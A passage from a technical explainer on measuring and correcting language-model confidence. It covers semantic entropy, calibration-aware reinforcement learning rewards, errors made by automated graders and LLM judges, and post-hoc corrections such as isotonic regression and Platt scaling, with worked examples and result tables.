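In practice, the share of samples in the group estimates this sum. A related measure, semantic entropy, uses all the groups instead of only the largest. It is −Σ P(k) ln P(k), which is zero when every sample has the same meaning and grows as the answers spread out.

Grouping can introduce its own errors. Agreement is higher if the second model groups "1912" with "about 1910" than if it separates them.

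### Sampled answers and weather ensembles

ECMWF's 50 altered runs and 50 sampled answers both yield a spread, and in both cases the share that gives a particular result is a natural first estimate of its probability. But ECMWF alters its runs deliberately to represent known uncertainties, while the sampled answers all come from one network and differ only through the random choice of tokens. If the training text often named Sydney as Australia's capital, most or all of the 50 answers could be "Sydney".

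Althoubi reports a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues drew 15 answers per question and separated the cases where all 15 gave the same wrong answer from other errors. Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for the unanimous errors was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Althoubi also cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is less certain because the students who ran the tests did not log the model version.

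Reasoning makes errors coincide more often. Althoubi tested this by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, with eight answers per problem on five benchmarks. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n_a* the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. If six of eight answers are wrong, and five of those six agree, *C* is 20/30, or 0.67. With reasoning on, the average *C* rose in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. Because the weights were the same in both modes, differences in training cannot explain the rise. It also appeared when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

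With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right also fell from 37% to 14%. Answers that agreed were therefore right more often overall, but when the model failed, its answers were more likely to agree.

A fitted correction can account for shared errors only on average. If 15% of unanimous answers in the record were wrong, the correction assigns 85% confidence to every unanimous answer, much as a weather correction widens an ensemble that is usually too narrow. It cannot be used to identify which of those answers are wrong. Other signals might help, but when Althoubi combined six of them on mathematics problems, there was no gain on other benchmarks.

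Weather services also combine models from several centres, which do not all have the same faults. The closest equivalent is to ask several companies' models, but Sánchez found that their errors also overlap. When at least one of the six models got a question wrong, at least four did so 47% of the time. Under more lenient grading, the figure was 14%, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

### Why training on text can produce calibrated answers

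Pre-training minimises log loss on the next token. Log loss is a proper score, which helps explain why the token probabilities of base models tend to be calibrated. It is less obvious why the probabilities of whole meanings should also be calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that, on a set of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, which is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer until the total is 60%, and raising the others in proportion, would reduce the log loss per question by

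0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023.

A well-trained model should already include such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They have only partial proofs that pre-training finds these adjustments.

The adjustment also has to be easy to learn. A network writes one token at a time, so it must start changing probabilities at the first token, which requires estimating how its finished answers will divide among meanings. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but in a long calculation the network usually cannot predict its final answer until it has done the work.

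The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or when models write out their reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

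Many post-trained models were overconfident, but the effect differed between three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained to minimise log loss, a proper score, and both were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with an objective that is not a proper score, was significantly miscalibrated. This supports the theory, though it is only one family of models. It also suggests that the wider gap Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured after post-training depends on the training objective, so post-training need not always cause it.

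Written reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics, making models underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

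The theory also doesn't predict calibration on every set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions, because such a set is unlike the training text as a whole. A base model can be calibrated across all trivia and still be confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and overconfidence costs nothing. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to include the Brier score. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

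R = y − (q − y)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get a perfect score. Log loss would not work in place of the Brier term, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

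Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would face real uncertainty. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics:

| Training and source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
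|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, classifier on activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reward, second model as classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated percentage | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% for every answer. RLCR lowered accuracy by only one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage reduced its ECE only to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was the best method in the table, but its average gap was still large, at 21 points.

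RLCR does not always improve the ranking. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the way the model's stated percentages cluster. Reinforcement learning shifts a model towards the sampled responses that earn more reward, so it makes a given percentage more or less likely in proportion to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never states 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% is right. After training, accuracy on a harder mathematics test was 39% lower than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower.

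To fix this, they train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. For each question they sample 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share that were right and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. They use equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the training covers the whole range. This improved both calibration and ranking with five reinforcement-learning methods.

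### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for two percentages, one before it reasons and one after it answers. The first should estimate how often the model would solve the question, since it has seen only the question at that point. The second should estimate how likely this particular answer is to be right.

The two percentages are rewarded differently. During training, the model answers each question several times. The reward for the first percentage is 1 − (q − r)², where *r* is the share of those attempts that succeeded. The reward for the second is 1 − (q − y)², where *y* is the result of the single attempt. The model is also rewarded for answering correctly and for using the correct format. All attempts at a question share the same *r*, so the first percentage initially received too weak a signal and collapsed to a few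 values. Finlay and colleagues therefore start with only the rewards for the first percentage and for format, and add the others later.

They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the second percentage on new mathematics problems and three unfamiliar sets. The last column below gives the Brier score of always stating the model's accuracy on that set:

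| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, CALIBER | Brier, CALIBER | Brier, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78% | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 82% | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| Graduate science | 7B | 38% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| Graduate science | 30B | 58% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| Trivia | 7B | 63% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
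| Trivia | 30B | 57% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 5% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

On mathematics, the smaller model's ECE was about half that of the best rival method that gives a single percentage. For the larger model, several methods performed almost equally well, and RLCR ranked answers slightly better. These results may slightly overstate performance, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

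Swapping the two targets tested whether matching each percentage to its own target matters. On mathematics, the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower with the swap. On all three unfamiliar sets, both models did better with the original targets, and the larger model's ECE was 12 to 15 points lower.

On SimpleQA, the models answered only about one question in 20 correctly, and their stated confidence was still far too high. Stating 5% confidence for every answer would have given a much better Brier score, but nobody could know that figure without first grading a sample of answers.

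### Combining training with outside correction

Only the developer can change a closed model's training, because that requires access to the weights, but anyone who can collect and grade answers can fit an outside correction. Unlike a change in training, an outside correction of a single score cannot add resolution, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The correction in *BAS* nearly closed the gap between confidence and accuracy on SimpleQA, but it left the five models with decision scores between 0.00 and 0.03, hardly better than declining every question.

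Training can improve the ranking itself. With CALIBER, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.81, against 0.50 after ordinary training. Better ranking matters most for models whose stated percentages barely vary. A correction fitted on GPT-5.6-sol's answers in Sánchez's test would lower its stated confidence from roughly 98% to 83%, but would give a user little help in deciding which answers to check.

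The two approaches can be used in sequence. On SimpleQA, the larger CALIBER model had an AUROC of 0.67, so its confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting the average error in each confidence bin would lower the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, or 0.399² = 0.159. The score would fall from 0.214 to 0.055 or less, close to the 0.047 from always giving the base rate as the confidence. This estimate is a best case because it fits and tests the correction on the same answers.

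A developer can also use the base model as a guide when graded answers are scarce. Luo and colleagues divided the post-trained model's token scores by a single number, which they chose so that its confidence and the way its answer formed across the layers resembled the base model's. Dividing by two would undo the doubling in the earlier example. The method used no graded answers, but it needs access to both models:

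| Model | ECE before | After matching the base model | After fitting on graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

For a third model, Gemma 3 27B, matching the base model reduced ECE from 23.8% to 5.2%.

Any outside correction has to be fitted after RLCR or CALIBER training, because that training changes how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct. A correction fitted on the earlier version's answers could make the new version's confidence too low.

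## Building a record of right and wrong answers

To fit a correction, someone has to decide whether each past answer was right. In weather forecasting an instrument does most of this work. A rain gauge gives the amount within hours, and the weather service checks the reading for faults. An answer in words needs a grader, and the usual kinds differ in speed and in the mistakes they make:

| Grader | Verdict arrives | Main weakness |
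|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | At once | Rejects right answers in other words |
| Software test | Within minutes | Misses faults it does not test for |
| Language model as judge | Within minutes | Error rates vary by task |
| Human expert | Hours or weeks | Expensive, and experts disagree |
| Later event, such as an election result | Days or years | Exists only for some questions |

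### Defining the unit and the outcome

The developers of MOS had to define "rain" before they could count how often it occurred. Dallavalle reports that they fitted separate equations for two six-hour periods and for the twelve-hour period containing both.

A record of answers needs similar decisions. The unit can be a whole answer, a single claim or a finished task. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, gives error rates for two of these units:

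| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o per claim, but slightly less accurate per response. o3's responses contained almost nine claims on average. If each claim had an independent 12.7% chance of being wrong, about 70% of responses would contain an error. The 22% figure is lower partly because it includes only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same responses. A correction fitted on single claims therefore can't be used to set the confidence for a whole response.

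Even with a checklist, scores can depend on how the criteria are written. Some medical benchmarks combine several requirements into one criterion. When *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split such criteria up on one of these benchmarks, the scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, though their ranking stayed the same.

The rule for marking an answer right also has to suit the task. Afrin and Shihab checked the last number in each arithmetic answer and ran official tests on programs. For summaries, they required a word-overlap score of at least 0.30 with a reference, which they call an imperfect proxy for correctness.

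Models may also decline to answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found 37 such cases among 180 responses and left them out of its main analysis. Excluding them gives the probability that an answer is right if the model attempts one, much as MOS gave the chance of snow if any precipitation fell. Counting them as failures gives the probability that the model attempts an answer and gets it right.

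### What grading errors do to the record

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the true share of right answers is *p*, the share that the grader accepts is

observed = 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.

A true accuracy of 90% then appears as 86.5%, and one of 30% as 35.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low accuracy and understates high accuracy. The two errors cancel where

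p = share of wrong answers accepted / (share of wrong accepted + share of right rejected),

which is 0.10/0.15, or 67%, in this example.

The same thing happens at every level of confidence. A correction fitted on these verdicts learns how often the grader accepts an answer, so it should never give a probability below 10% or above 95%. A hospital that needs to recognise answers with a 1% chance of error could not use it.

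Grading errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong correction. Feng and colleagues had two models answer short factual questions and state their confidence. They graded the answers by exact match, fitted corrections on some of the questions, and chose the method with the best Brier score. They then tested it on 141 new answers that people had also graded. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so it put accuracy at 48% instead of 82%.

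The chosen methods beat the raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points under exact-match grading but were worse by 0.103 under human grading. If a user accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen methods would lose 57 right answers per 100 and screen out only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with 255 new questions, the raw confidence again did better under human grading, but only by 0.017, which could be chance.

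For example, one of their answers was right, with a raw confidence of 1.00 and a corrected confidence of 0.72. Its Brier penalties should be 0 and 0.08, so the correction does slightly worse. But exact-match grading marked it wrong, which changed the penalties to 1.00 and 0.52 and made the correction look much better.

The grader and the confidence score can also share a bias. The probability a model gives to a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and some automatic graders are also sensitive to length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues prove that a shared bias distorts AUROC comparisons between confidence measures in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). Of the seven types of grader they tested, language models used as judges were the least biased by length.

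### Working back to the true accuracy

If the grader's error rates are known, a developer can solve the equation above for *p*:

p = (observed − 0.10) / 0.85.

Working backward from an observed 35.5% gives 30% again. In general, the developer takes the observed share of answers accepted, subtracts the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and divides by the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts. Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening tests in 1978. The developer can also apply it to a fitted correction, one confidence level at a time, as long as the grader's error rates are the same at every level.

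The developer must estimate the automatic grader's error rates by having people grade some answers as well. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers graded by hand, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for this grader. Running the automatic grader on a million more answers would not reduce that margin.

Misestimating the grader's error rates distorts the result more. If the grader actually accepts 30% of wrong answers, a true accuracy of 30% is measured as 49.5%, and the formula above corrects that only to 46%.

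*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much the rates can vary. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models on exam questions, without seeing the final answers, and decided whether it led to the correct one. On law questions, one judge accepted 86% of the right answers from the model Gemma 3, but also 72% of the wrong ones. It put Gemma's accuracy at 72%, when the true figure was 33%. Because the formula divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates, which was only 0.14, it gave an estimate of 2%, with a range from 0% to 38%.

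In biology, the same judge accepted 99% of right answers from the other model, Qwen 2.5, but only 75% of those from Gemma. Gemma was five points more accurate than Qwen, but it came out 13 points behind in the raw verdicts and 33 points behind when the formula was applied with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers. A developer who reuses the judge's error rates on one model for another can therefore get a worse estimate than with no adjustment.

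Another method takes the judge's average verdict and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on a hand-graded sample. Fiedler found a refined version of this method the most stable. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased when the true accuracy of the hand-graded answers differs from that of the full record, while the Rogan–Gladen formula only needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both. Drawing the hand-graded sample at random from the record avoids this bias.

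Human grades are sometimes more useful without the judge. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for the judge and formula together to give a better estimate than the same number of human grades alone. If the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time for a model with 50% accuracy, and about 93% of the time for a model with 90% accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbots met this condition, though one did on an easier benchmark.

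### How often judges err

Judges make few mistakes when they have a reliable answer key and the answers are short. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with an exact rule on 99.3% of about 70,000 answers to mathematics problems. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement with a human on factual questions. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge correctly assessed 92% of facts in short answers and 94% in long ones.

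Overall agreement can hide errors that mostly go one way. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people on legal questions and found 88% agreement, but the judge rejected 15% of the right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders and found that rule-based checkers mostly reject right answers, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. The table puts some of these results side by side, with a later test by Feng and colleagues on 384 factual answers:

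| Grader and task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, factual questions (Feng and colleagues) | 18% | 1% |
| Model judge with answer key, factual questions (Feng and colleagues) | 80% | 3% |
| Model judge, legal questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | 85% | 3% |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics (Gupta and Joshi) | 90% | 0% |
| Model judge, mathematics (Gupta and Joshi) | 84% | 34% |

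For longer work, studies often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked 18 models to check one requirement at a time. The best reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding agents' logs. Two groups of human graders agreed on only 90.4% of the same material, so some verdicts were hard for people too. On mathematical proofs, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found balanced accuracies from 76.6% to 87.7%.

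Judges have more trouble without an answer key. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that such judges reject more right answers on hard problems and miss more errors from strong models. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge in that study rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a model is also less confident on hard problems, the judge's error rate changes with the confidence score, and using one formula for the whole record will give the wrong correction.

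A panel of judges helps less than expected because different models make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models checked medical answers that another judge had graded wrongly. They repeated its error 56% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if their errors had been independent. The three models' median verdict did not beat the most accurate single judge in any of the comparisons.

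### Faulty answer keys and tests

A judge's grades can only be as accurate as the reference answers it uses. In *Theoria* (2026), two judges agreed on 184 of 185 answers to questions whose reference answers experts had already checked. Many benchmarks have had no such check. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six of them. On the three with questions from public sources, the physicists examined 152 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed only four to the model. The others came from faulty questions, faulty reference answers or graders that failed to recognise an equivalent formula.

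On another of the six, which covers condensed matter theory, repairing the questions and reference answers raised the model's score from 61% to 87%. If the model had stated 85% confidence in every answer, it would have looked badly overconfident before the repairs and well calibrated after them. Some of the overconfidence measured in language models may therefore come from grading errors.

Software tests have similar faults. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in one test suite, 24 of which rejected correct work. Agreement between models can help find such defects, but doesn't prove that they exist. In one case, three models gave the same currency figures, which differed from the reference, and the reference contained a scale factor missing from the specification. In another, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference,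 but the reference was right.

### Answers that nobody checks

Weather stations record both dry and wet days, but chatbot users check only some of the answers they get. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a raw confidence of 0.9, and 800 are right. If users complain about 30% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, about 2% of the right ones, their complaints will cover 60 wrong answers and 16 right ones. The accuracy calculated from those complaints alone would be 21% instead of 80%.

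A company can check some answers more often than others without distorting the record, as long as the choice depends only on the confidence score. For example, it might check half of its low-confidence answers and 5% of the rest. At each score, the share of checked answers that are right would still match, on average, the share among all answers, and the correction uses only that share. The record becomes distorted when people choose answers for some other reason connected with correctness, such as a figure that looks odd.

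Published error rates often come from selected cases. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content using deliberately difficult conversations, and warns in the system card that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Claimer's *Public evidence library* records that OpenAI reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims from GPT-5.5 Instant in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This figure compares two models on hard cases, but doesn't measure how likely an ordinary answer is to be right.

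Reviews of graders can be selective too. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and it removed flawed questions only from the failures. Both limitations make the corrected scores too high. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) also asked experts to explain an agent's failures and found correct work that its graders had rejected.

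The simplest remedy is a random audit, in which a computer picks which answers to check before anyone has seen them. If about 80% of answers at some confidence level are right, checking 250 answers at that level gives the percentage to within five percentage points. Doing this for ten confidence levels would take 2,500 checks. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 items, or roughly 12 minutes each.

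An audit can check doubtful answers more often than others if it records each answer's chance of being checked and weights each checked answer by the inverse of that chance. In their later test, Feng and colleagues had people grade all 167 answers on which their new grader disagreed with at least one of three other graders, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831. Each of those 233 therefore counted as about 3.6 answers.

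The same weighting would correct the record of complaints, since 60/0.30 gives 200 wrong answers and 16/0.02 gives 800 right ones. But a company doesn't normally know how likely its users are to complain, and would need a random audit to find out. Weighting also can't account for a type of answer that nobody ever checks.

### Questions the model has already seen

Benchmark questions are easy to grade because they come with answers, but they may be harder or easier than the questions users ask. SimpleQA's questions are hard, for example, so a correction fitted to them would probably set confidence too low for answers to everyday questions.

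Contamination has the opposite effect. A model's training data may include a public question and its answer, so the model may recall the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on each of 1,000 benchmark questions. Its training data included 400 of them, and it gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 74%, so confidence corrected to that figure would be 14 points too high on new questions. Ansari and colleagues note this risk for the three physics benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations.

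One remedy is to write new questions and keep them private, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did for their confidence test. Another is to use questions about events after the model's training data ends. Both kinds become less useful over time, because later models may train on newer text, and a private question stops being entirely private once a tester sends it to a company's server.

### Who holds the record

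Developers hold the largest collections of real questions and answers. OpenAI's factuality chart came from actual ChatGPT traffic, but it gives only totals. An outsider would need the model's confidence in each answer, and whether the answer was judged correct, to fit a correction. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes estimating how often disallowed content appears in user traffic with identifying details removed. Checking facts this way is harder because a grader may need the details of a medical or legal case that identify the person.

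A business that uses a model can build a record from its own questions, if its agreements with customers allow it. It may also learn the outcome later, for example when a tax office rejects a return. To fit a correction, it needs only each answer's confidence, verdict, chance of being checked, question type and model version, so it could delete the text of the questions and answers after grading. But then it could not regrade the answers if the grader proved faulty, or ask a new model the old questions.

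## Fitting a correction to a language model's answers

Once someone has graded a batch of answers, fitting the correction is easy. The record has two columns, the raw confidence *s* and the verdict *y*, and a computer needs only seconds to find a function *g* that turns the confidence into a probability. The developer fits *g* on one part of the record and tests it on the rest. Most work on language models uses one of four methods, all of which predate chatbots.

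### Four methods

The simplest is histogram binning, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed in 2001. The developer divides the scale of raw confidence into bins and replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of its answers that were right:

g(s) = right answers in the bin / all answers in the bin.

In the invented batch of 1,000 answers, the model was right 75% of the time when it stated 0.95, 50% when it stated 0.75 and 20% when it stated 0.55. With a separate bin for each level, *g* returns 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2. With one bin from 0.5 to 0.8 and another above it, the two lower levels share a bin that has 170 right answers out of 400, so *g* returns 0.425 for both.

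Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It looks for the function that minimises

Σ (g(s_i) − y_i)²

among all functions that never fall as *s* rises. The computer finds it by merging neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency drops, the same procedure that draws reliability diagrams without chosen bins. In the batch of 1,000 the frequencies already rise, so nothing merges and the result is again 0.75, 0.50 and 0.20. If 60 of the 100 answers at 0.55 had been right, that group would have done better than the one at 0.75. The two would then merge, and both levels would become 210/400, or 0.525.

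Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, as the American weather service did for snow in 1972. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, write it as

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w × logit(s) + b])), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

The logit is 0 at a confidence of 50%, positive above that and negative below. The slope *w* stretches or squeezes the logits, and the intercept *b* shifts them all up or down. The fitted values of *w* and *b* are those that minimise log loss on the record. A stated confidence of 100% has an infinite logit, so the developer has to lower it slightly before fitting.

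For the 1,000 answers, the best values are *w* = 0.73 and *b* = −1.00. A confidence of 0.75 has a logit of 1.10, which becomes 0.73 × 1.10 − 1.00 = −0.20, and the corrected confidence is 0.45.

Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, has only one number to fit. It divides the network's scores by a temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities:

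P(A) = exp(z_A/T) / [exp(z_A/T) + exp(z_B/T) + exp(z_C/T) + exp(z_D/T)].

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. If the scores for answers A to D are 5, 3, 2 and 2, A has a probability of 81% at *T* = 1, 55% at *T* = 2 and 44% at *T* = 3. A is still the most probable answer at all three temperatures.

If the only raw confidence is a single number for "right" or "wrong", temperature scaling becomes

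g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit(s)/T)),

which is Platt scaling without the intercept. This leaves it unable to correct the 1,000 answers properly. The logit of 0.75 is positive, and it stays positive whatever temperature divides it, so the corrected confidence always stays above 0.5. The answers at that level were right exactly half the time, and those at 0.55 only a fifth of the time. The best temperature is about 3:

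| Method | 0.95 becomes | 0.75 becomes | 0.55 becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.259 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.216 |
| Histogram binning, two bins | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.210 |
| Platt scaling | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.205 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.204 |

The table favours the more flexible methods, because it scores each correction on the same answers used to fit it. If the record held only 20 answers in the same proportions, with 12 at 0.95, six at 0.75 and two at 0.55, there would be a 64% chance that both answers at 0.55 were wrong. Isotonic regression would then give every later answer at that level a confidence of zero. Platt scaling is less prone to such extremes because it uses all 20 answers to set the corrected confidence at each level. Yeh and colleagues tried all four methods on answers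 from open models and found that Platt scaling consistently did best.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version between the two extremes for multiple-choice questions, with a separate temperature and shift for each option. It could correct a model that picks option C too often, which a single temperature can't do.

### Why the ranking stays the same

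Suppose a wrong answer has a raw confidence of 0.9 and a right one 0.8. If the correction *g* never falls as the raw confidence *s* rises, *g*(0.9) is at least as large as *g*(0.8), so the wrong answer still ranks at least as high. The same holds for every pair of answers. A strictly increasing correction also creates no ties, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The curve fitted by isotonic regression often has flat stretches, which turn some pairs of right and wrong answers into ties. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC can move slightly in either direction. But the correction never moves a right answer above a wrong one that ranked higher before.

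A correction that is not an increasing function of one score can change how answers rank by confidence. In Althoubi's test of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning on, wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones. Platt scaling with a negative *w* would reverse that ranking, so right answers would tend to get higher confidence.

Temperature scaling can also change how answers to different multiple-choice questions rank by confidence, because it rescales the scores of all four options. Suppose a model gives its answer 60% on each of two questions. On the first, one other option has nearly all the remaining 40%, and on the second, the three other options share it equally. At *T* = 2, the model's confidence falls to about 55% on the first and 41% on the second. This reordering helps only if answers with several rivals are wrong more often.

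### How many graded answers a correction needs

High confidence needs a surprisingly long record. Suppose a developer wants to state 99.9% for answers at the top of the scale. If the true accuracy there were only 99.9%, the chance of *n* answers in a row without an error would be 0.999ⁿ. For a clean run to be good evidence that accuracy is at least that high, this chance should be small, say 5%:

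0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The same calculation gives these figures for other levels:

| Confidence to support | Answers needed, without a single error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

All of these answers must come from the top of the scale, so the whole record has to be larger. A single error raises the last figure to about 4,700. The grader also has to be nearly perfect, because a grader that rejects 1 in 100 correct answers would report about 30 errors in 3,000 correct answers.

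Isotonic regression doesn't account for how few answers a group contains. If the 12 answers with the highest raw confidence were all right, it assigns 100% to later answers like them, although a model with a true accuracy of 80% could also get 12 in a row right. One wrong answer among the later ones would then make the log loss infinite. A common precaution is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each group, which here gives 13/14, or 93%.

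A much shorter record is enough to remove severe overconfidence. *BAS* fitted isotonic regression for GPT-oss-120B on different numbers of graded SimpleQA answers, then tested each version on 1,000 others. Before correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 64%.

| Graded answers used for the fit | ECE after correction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23.9% |
| 25 | 13.7% |
| 50 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 9.3% |
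| 250 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% |

The correction fitted to 100 answers did worse than the one fitted to 50, which shows how much results from such small samples vary. The correction probably needed so few answers because fitting it was mainly a matter of estimating the model's overall accuracy on these questions, which was only about 12%. Fifty answers give that figure to within about nine points, but they give almost no information about which answers, if any, deserve 99% confidence.

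### What correction achieved on SimpleQA

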